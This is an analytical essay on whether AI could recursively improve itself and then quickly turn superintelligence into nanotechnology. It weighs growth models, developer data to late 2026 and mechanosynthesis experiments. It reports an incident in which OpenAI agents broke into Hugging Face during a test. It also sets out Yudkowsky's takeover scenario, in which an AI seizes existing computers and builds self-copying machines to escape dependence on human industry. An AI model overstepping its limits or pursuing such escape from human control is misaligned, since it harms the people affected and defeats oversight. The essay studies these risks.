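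The same spending record supports both answers, and it is poor, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that most companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of frontier-sized experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same company and year, with 90% of research computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, since it drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power another way.

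Knowing how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment would settle the matter. They already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If they can learn just as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full size, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving makes research faster without changing whether it keeps accelerating. To change that, AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They might, since this is the kind of research problem they would be working on.

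In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by 40%, which suggests that they do not see computing power as a hard limit. But they have not worked under that constraint, and a million new researchers sharing the same chips would each be slowed more than one researcher with a tenth of them.

Forethought models a case between these extremes, in which labour and computing power have fixed weights. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of computing at about two thirds, which lowers their range from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6 when the number of chips is fixed. The estimates behind the tenfold projection therefore imply a slowdown when experiments are counted this way.

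### Data

Language models get most of their knowledge from internet text. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write more examples for a model to imitate, but an AI that surpasses them may have little to learn from those examples.

Developers have found a way round this in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which succeed, and the model learns from the results. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change training code and quickly measure whether the change helped. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment on living cells, which is slow and expensive and often gives ambiguous results.

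A shortage of data may therefore limit what the improvement loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI software, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities improve. An AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient while its skill in medicine or engineering rose no faster than before.

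This would leave a serious gap between the second and third links of Yudkowsky's argument. He assumed that a mind able to rewrite itself could also solve protein folding and design molecular machines. Narrow gains may eventually improve performance in other fields, but nobody has measured how much or how soon.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Progress in one part of AI research can stall because of another part. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each uses half of the total computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Growth would speed up briefly, and then the other process would limit further gains until AI learned to improve that too.

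Tadepalli's model is the most careful attempt to work out whether AI would learn the remaining tasks fast enough. In the model, efficiency (research output per chip) and capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) must each have a return above 1, because neither can make up for the other. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 more. Unless efficiency improves, the total cannot exceed the work of 11,000 researchers, however many kinds of task the AI learns.

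The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. In the model's logarithmic units, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07. At that return, each doubling of research effort slightly more than doubles the amount of research a chip can do.

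Capability is harder to observe, because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes about 46% of its growth to better software. From this and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. On these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human share by nearly 70% a year, which gives a capability return of 3.45. A reduction of less than 30% a year would be enough.

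Both central estimates are above 1, so the model predicts an explosion if they are taken at face value. The ranges around them are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
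| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% reflects the ranges he chose, which came from scattered studies of past progress, so he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The efficiency figure is also the least certain input. It is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Used alone, the estimate based on the falling price of running models would give a return of about 1.36, while the one that counts only improvements that help at every scale of training would give about 0.1. No explosions happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but they happened in 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth.

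The capability estimate bases the spread of long tasks on only 15 tests, which took people between four and 18.5 hours, while real research projects last for months. If Tadepalli had started from tasks longer than one hour instead, the capability return would have been about 1.4, still above the threshold but much closer to it.

The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic reading is right, an explosion is less likely than in the simulations. Another omission would make an explosion more likely, because the model counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker. The model doesn't cover fully automated research either. Using a model that includes hardware research, Davidson and several economists similarly found that sufficiently fast automation can in principle set off an explosion even though some tasks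 are hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop instead of working through the list of tasks. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to continue without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, which means a gain of at least 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive.

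By this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate on its own. But the 9% figure depends on people's impressions of their own productivity. It has also been rising, and the model allows it to pass 15%.

### Long training runs

A leading model can take three months or more to train, which is too long to produce even one new generation during a takeoff that lasts weeks.

Better software can make training faster. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a certain level of ability, a developer can reach that level in half the time on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden included this in a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical simulation without this requirement, it took about five doublings of software efficiency to double the pace. With the requirement, it took about six, because one more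 doubling went into shortening the training run, and the results barely changed.

Still, a takeoff within weeks would require spending a lot of efficiency gains on shortening training runs. Cutting a three-month run to a single day takes a 90-fold efficiency gain, or about six and a half doublings, which the developer can no longer use to make the model more capable. Some training steps also must happen in sequence, so adding chips or improving the code may not shorten them indefinitely.

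A developer can also improve an existing model without training a new one, by giving it better tools, letting it think for longer or training it further on selected problems. These changes are much quicker, and they come closest to the self-editing program that Yudkowsky had in mind. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how far such methods can go.

### How far software can improve

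Even if nothing slowed the loop, it would stop when there was nothing left to improve. A fixed set of chips performs a fixed number of operations per second, and every task takes some minimum number of operations, however good the software is. Nobody knows what that minimum is for intelligence.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. They suppose that an AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. On those figures, AI training could become ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for anything from a hundred to a million times.

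Davidson and Houlden think that human learning is far from the limit. A brain has around a hundred trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of information in thirty years, counting one per second. AI developers would consider that far too little data for a network of that size. People also spend most of their waking hours on things unrelated to their profession, and brain signals travel slowly. For these reasons, Davidson and Houlden add a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, counting both more chips and better software.

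Davidson and Houlden admit that their estimates of the limits to software improvement involve a fair amount of guesswork. Their lowest limit is a gain more than a thousand times larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The computation needed to match that model fell about 700-fold in seven years. Particular parts of the software have much closer limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its use of the chip.

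With this ceiling in place, Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress after AI took over all AI research, keeping the number of chips fixed. They assumed that automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with 8 as the middle value. Their results, rounded as they recommend, are the probabilities that several years of AI progress would happen in a short time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
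|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

GPT-2 came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT, which came out three years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Two such advances in quick succession, starting from AI that already matched the best human researchers, would be a drastic change. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that six years of progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking four times as fast.

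The figures apply only if AI has already automated the research completely and nobody pauses to check what it is doing. They also depend on Davidson and Houlden's choice to assign half of research to computing power. Ho and Whitfill's share of two thirds would make an explosion less likely. But companies would presumably keep buying chips, which would add to the progress.

### Weeks or hours

Comparing these results with the 2001 forecast requires assuming how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence. Nobody knows the amount, but three and ten years of progress at the recent pace are reasonable test cases.

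| Pace compared with recent years | Time for 3 years of progress | Time for 10 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 3 years 4 months |
| 10 times | 16 weeks | 1 year |
| 30 times | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| 150 times | 1 week | 3½ weeks |
| 1,100 times | 1 day | 3 days |

Davidson and Houlden think that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works, though their simulations give about a 10% chance of a four-month burst at that speed. If superintelligence is only a few years of progress away, a takeoff of several weeks is at the edge of what they consider possible, and a takeoff of hours is far outside it.

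The projection by Chan and colleagues looks closer to Yudkowsky's picture when extended further. Progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months, a hundred times within the next two months, and a thousand times within another week. By then software would have improved about 50-million-fold, which is below Davidson and Houlden's ceiling. With the lower λ of 0.6, though, a thousandfold pace would require 18 orders of magnitude of software improvement, more than even their most generous limit.

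At a thousand times the present pace, software efficiency would double about every three hours. Developers, or the AIs that had replaced them, would repeatedly have to devise, test and deploy an improvement within that time, using the chips they already had. New chip factories take years to build, so extra computing power could come only from existing machines, perhaps ones the AI took over, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008. r would also have to stay high throughout, although it must fall below 1 before software reaches its limits.

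Even in this extreme case, speed grows rapidly for more than a year before the final days. None of these models shows the "sharp snap upwards" that Yudkowsky expected in 1998, partly because smooth progress is built into all of them. They extrapolate from about a decade of neural networks. If Byrnes is right that a quite different learning algorithm remains to be found, we can learn almost nothing from the record of present methods about how fast the new one would improve.

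## What AI progress up to late 2026 shows

By late 2026, the leading developers were using AI to improve AI. It wrote most of their code and carried out many of their experiments, while people still chose the problems and judged the results. The developers publish figures on how much of the work AI does, but it is harder to find out how much AI speeds up their research.

### What the developers count

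The fullest account is Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic stated in an October securities filing that Claude's share had passed 90% and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

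The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much it speeds up research. Even if AI writes all of an engineer's code, the engineer may still spend the afternoon waiting for a training run. More code does not always mean more progress either. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and human review of the code has become a bottleneck.

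In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a measure closer to research itself, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from 1% or less early in the year. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is accurate, the effect on speed could be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

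OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly measures how long agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, spend working. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. An hour of agent time may produce nothing useful, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures imply. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

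OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Doing experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's tests show a similar division of labour. In one, Claude must speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs did not become 52 times as fast.

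In a larger project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

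Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking various models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. AI can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but choosing a research programme requires much better judgement.

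### How much faster research has become

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate the gain in research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output per researcher. He lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The true figure would be lower if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if researchers now make many tools they barely need.

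Research also depends on chips. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. Applying both steps to the 45-fold increase in the October filing would make research 2.8 times as fast, but it seems more likely that much of the newest code adds little.

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making everyone work four times as fast. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times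 as much value.

People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a later trial, some developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound.

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95%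 range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. According to Globaia, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

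However, the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. It covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

A doubled pace of progress does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did little of the research then, and the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic had not yet begun to grow, so one new method can evidently produce an acceleration of this size.

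### Time horizons

METR's time horizons cover a longer period. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Over that last year the time horizon grew eightfold, doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. For Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tests contain too few longer tasks.

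These results are strong, but a 50% success rate on a well-defined task is far from running a research project. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had little early data for comparison. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

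### Better algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

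This favours a software intelligence explosion. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of experiments might still stop the acceleration. There may also be less room for improvement. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to train an AI that can automate AI research, instead of the 10²⁸ that Davidson and Houlden assumed, developers would already have used up two of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement in their estimate.

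### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

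Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, though some mentioned that firm believers often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Anthropic's tests of judgement fit that expectation so far.

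The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are also old by the field's standards. One participant suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours and thought reaching it might take another five doublings, but by spring 2026 fewer than two doublings remained.

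### Scoring the old predictions

| Prediction | Record up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: a seed AI by 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: an AI that rewrites itself takes off within weeks or hours | Has not happened; models help to make their successors over months |
| Hanson, 2008: most progress comes from many small improvements | Mostly right, with rare exceptions such as the transformer |
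| Christiano, 2018: very useful AI comes before overwhelmingly powerful AI | Right so far |
| Christiano, 2018: world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Undecided; growth is nowhere near 19% a year |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: the decisive AI is a strange prototype, possibly from a neglected corner of the field | No sign of it yet |
| Byrnes, 2025: language models stall well short of superintelligence | Undecided, but harder to defend than a year ago |

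The gradualists have described the path of AI progress more accurately. Progress has come through large, expensive training runs at several competing companies, and people were using AI widely before any superintelligence existed. People can also still interrupt the self-improvement loop. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

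But those who expected rapid gains also have considerable evidence. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Hanson's comparison with farming and industry gave little reason to expect AI to go from routine programming help to results like these within a few years.

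In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly bet on the growth of coding assistants, and the growth since then fits both of their views. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Christiano can point out that the rise was not sudden. Yudkowsky had refused to rule out a leap within two years, and output per person, which was flat until 2024, has since made something very like one.

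Shorter-term forecasts have erred in both directions. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged the forecast wrong after seven months, even for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's filing reports that level for September 2026, about a year and a half after the prediction. In the other direction, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extreme.

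### After full automation

All of this evidence comes from years of gradual progress in which people did an essential part of the research, so it cannot show what will happen when they no longer do. Progress may speed up sharply, because human time has been limiting it. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected such a speedup once models could reliably judge their own answers. But AI might instead immediately hit the next limit, such as too few chips for experiments.

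Rapid progress is no better a guide. Theorems are among the easiest results to check, so an AI's ability to prove them is little evidence that it can choose research directions, where nobody can mark the answer. The doubled pace at Anthropic could be the start of a compounding process or a one-time gain from handing routine work to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, ten years of progress will take five.

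Chan and colleagues think that AI does not yet contribute enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. To better measure the returns to research effort, they want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Only the companies have those figures, and they publish only some of them.

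## From better reasoning to new technology

A superintelligent AI would still have to turn its intelligence into technology. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new machine isn't finished once the reasoning is correct, because it also has to work. The third link in Yudkowsky's argument is that a superintelligence would get from reasoning to working machines very quickly, and he had molecular nanotechnology in mind.

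### Drexler's nanofactories

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", devices that would build things, including more assemblers, with atomic precision. He named self-copying assemblers alongside thinking machines as threats to life on Earth. He later restated the idea of assemblers in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

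Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, called mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so it can react only there. The smallest devices would make molecular parts, larger ones would assemble them, and conveyors and computers would connect the stages. This nanofactory would fit on a desk and could build another one. Drexler expected a single device to carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer chip switches. He also expected enormous output, because moving parts a million times smaller can operate a million times as often.

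He thought engineers would have to build a nanofactory in stages. They would first make simple molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, use these to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines.

Nanotechnology mattered to Yudkowsky because it would free an AI from human industry. A chip factory needs equipment, chemicals and spare parts from many companies, so an AI that wants more chips needs many people to cooperate. Someone has to build the first self-copying machine, but that machine and its copies can build the rest. If the first weighed a millionth of a gram and the number of machines doubled every day, they would weigh about a million tonnes after 60 days, provided they did not run out of materials or energy. Nanotechnology would therefore supply most of the fourth link, the step to large physical capacity, as well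 as the third.

In later writing, Yudkowsky described a two-stage route. The AI designs proteins that assemble into simple machines, which then build sturdier, non-biological machines that can copy themselves. He again presents this as a lower bound. The stages follow much the same order as in Drexler's plan, but Drexler described a large engineering programme in which people would develop and test each part, whereas Yudkowsky's AI does nearly all of the development by thinking.

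### The dispute with Smalley

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He said that a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space because they are themselves made of atoms. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

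Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so the machine only has to position the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out reactions and make proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it counted against Drexler. Known enzymes work in water, he said, so they cannot make anything unstable in water, and no living thing makes steel, titanium or crystals of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that a machine can do much of the work of an enzyme and its surrounding water by lining up the reactants and keeping other molecules away. Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but thought they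 would usually react in the wrong way. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Smalley's argument about fingers fails because it applies to a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's argument about the short list is much harder to dismiss. Nobody can say from general principles how many reactions will work when a machine presses molecules together, and in 2003 hardly any experiments had tested this.

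### Eighteen carbon atoms

Two of Drexler's allies, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had begun using computers to design tools that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, which is strong enough for small machine parts. In 2008 the physicist Philip Moriarty, at the University of Nottingham, began a project to try this kind of chemistry in the laboratory. After ten months his group had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, so it switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

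Part of the research had continued unnoticed, though by 2023 it all appeared to have stopped. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, explains that patent applications had replaced journal articles. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of a start-up that was already at work in 2008.

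In May 2026 the company's researchers reported that they could place pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They stand specially made molecules upright on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and move a second piece of silicon, coated with hydrogen, above them. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the spot where they want the carbon, which makes that spot reactive, and lower it towards one of the molecules. The carbon bonds to the silicon, and when they pull the two surfaces apart, the pair usually stays on the second piece. They don't know beforehand exactly how close to go, so they approach in steps of less than half the length of the carbon pair and take an image after each step until something changes.

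They used this method to arrange nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X. They also added second pairs to earlier ones, making chains of four carbon atoms. The steps succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. Building two of these chains side by side takes four steps, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed.

These results count against Smalley's view that precise chemistry requires something like an enzyme in a liquid, because the reactions happen between dry surfaces in a vacuum, at four degrees above absolute zero. But the list of reactions is very short. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article about the experiments, points out that they do not amount to a molecular assembler. At a success rate of 93% per step, only about one attempt in 1,400 would complete 100 steps without a mistake, and a nanofactory would need vastly more steps. The company hopes to sell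 this technology and keeps most of its data private, so other laboratories cannot yet check much of the work.

Researchers have made more progress on Drexler's first stage, machines that assemble themselves in liquid. They can fold DNA into chosen shapes, a method called DNA origami, and some of the structures can move. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) summarises a review that finds major advances in design but continuing problems with stability, manufacturing and large-scale production.

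Molecular nanotechnology has taken longer than Drexler and Yudkowsky expected. In 1995 Drexler's rough estimate for its arrival was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. Their errors show that the difficulties are easy to underestimate from theory alone, but not how long a superintelligence would need, because both forecasts were about what people would achieve.

### Why experiments are necessary

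A superintelligence could learn far more than people do from existing data, but it could not learn facts missing from the data. A new kind of machine depends on many such facts, including how its parts stick, bend, wear out and react with stray molecules. To learn them, the AI would have to build prototypes, see how they failed, and try again.

Engineers sometimes design a complicated machine that works the first time. For example, a good engineer can draw a new circuit board, send the drawing to a factory and get back a working product, because other people have already tested every chip and resistor on the board and recorded how each one behaves. Nobody has a similar catalogue of tested parts for a nanofactory.

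In principle, the AI could calculate the missing facts. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and electrons well enough for almost any chemical purpose, but the equations are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. With one of the most accurate standard methods, doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about 128 times as long. With a popular faster method, doubling the size makes it take only eight times as long, but the results are less reliable. Simulating how molecules move also requires steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so following a protein for a thousandth of a second takes around a trillion steps.

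People who work on mechanosynthesis say that such calculations rarely match the laboratory closely enough to plan a reaction. There were signs of this in the early work on diamond. In one simulation, the best tool failed to leave its carbon pair on the surface four times out of five, but in a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool succeeded every time.

The Canadian experiments are a clearer example because they have a measured result. When the researchers pull the two surfaces apart, either the carbon's bond to the tool breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon, as intended, or its bond to the silicon breaks and the carbon stays on the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the bond to the tool as 5.200 electronvolts and that of the bond to the silicon as 5.139, about 1% weaker, so the bond to the silicon should break first. But in the laboratory, the bond to the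 tool broke in more than nine out of ten attempts. A fuller simulation of the whole movement gives the right result, but the researchers used it to help explain an outcome they had already observed.

Small changes in the set-up also had large effects. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), from the same company, used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This limited them to about five steps in a row when making a particular pattern. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of one germanium atom. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Theory had led them to expect an improvement, but they had to make and test the tool to find out how well it worked.

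If a reaction between a few dozen atoms is this hard to predict, a machine with millions of moving parts will need a lot of testing. An AI could not easily hide the purpose of the tests, because it would learn little about nanomachines from experiments on unrelated subjects. Anyone who controlled the laboratories might therefore be able to delay the technology for years.

### How a superintelligence might need fewer experiments

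This objection shows that an AI would need experiments, but not how many. People often run uninformative experiments, overlook patterns in the results, and take months to decide what to try next. A superintelligence would waste much less. It could also build with a few stiff, simple parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, since making one working machine doesn't require predicting how every possible molecule behaves. Once it had tested those parts thoroughly, it could design larger machines using simple rules about them, just as engineers design circuits without solving the equations for every electron.

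The AI could also run many experiments at once. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have already developed an AI system that moves individual molecules into place. An AI with a thousand such systems could try a thousand designs in the time one laboratory now takes to try one.

But running experiments in parallel helps only if they don't depend on one another. Suppose a project requires 1,000 one-day experiments. If they are all independent, a thousand instruments can finish them in a day. If they fall into 100 rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the project takes at least 100 days no matter how many instruments the AI has. The AI would also need to get the instruments. Few laboratories have them, and building more takes time and human help until robots can do it.

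Yudkowsky replies that people made the same kind of argument about proteins. He recalls being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how a protein folds. He considered this the hardest step on the route to nanotechnology, and claimed only that an AI could solve it for special proteins chosen to be predictable. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind AI system without general intelligence, predicted the shapes of most natural proteins with high accuracy.

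AlphaFold's success is a good reason to doubt claims that a scientific problem is unsolvable because exact calculation would take too long. AlphaFold found patterns that made the exact calculation unnecessary, but it found them in the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which laboratories had worked out by experiment over several decades. No comparable collection exists for the parts of nanomachines, and someone would have to do the experiments to create one.

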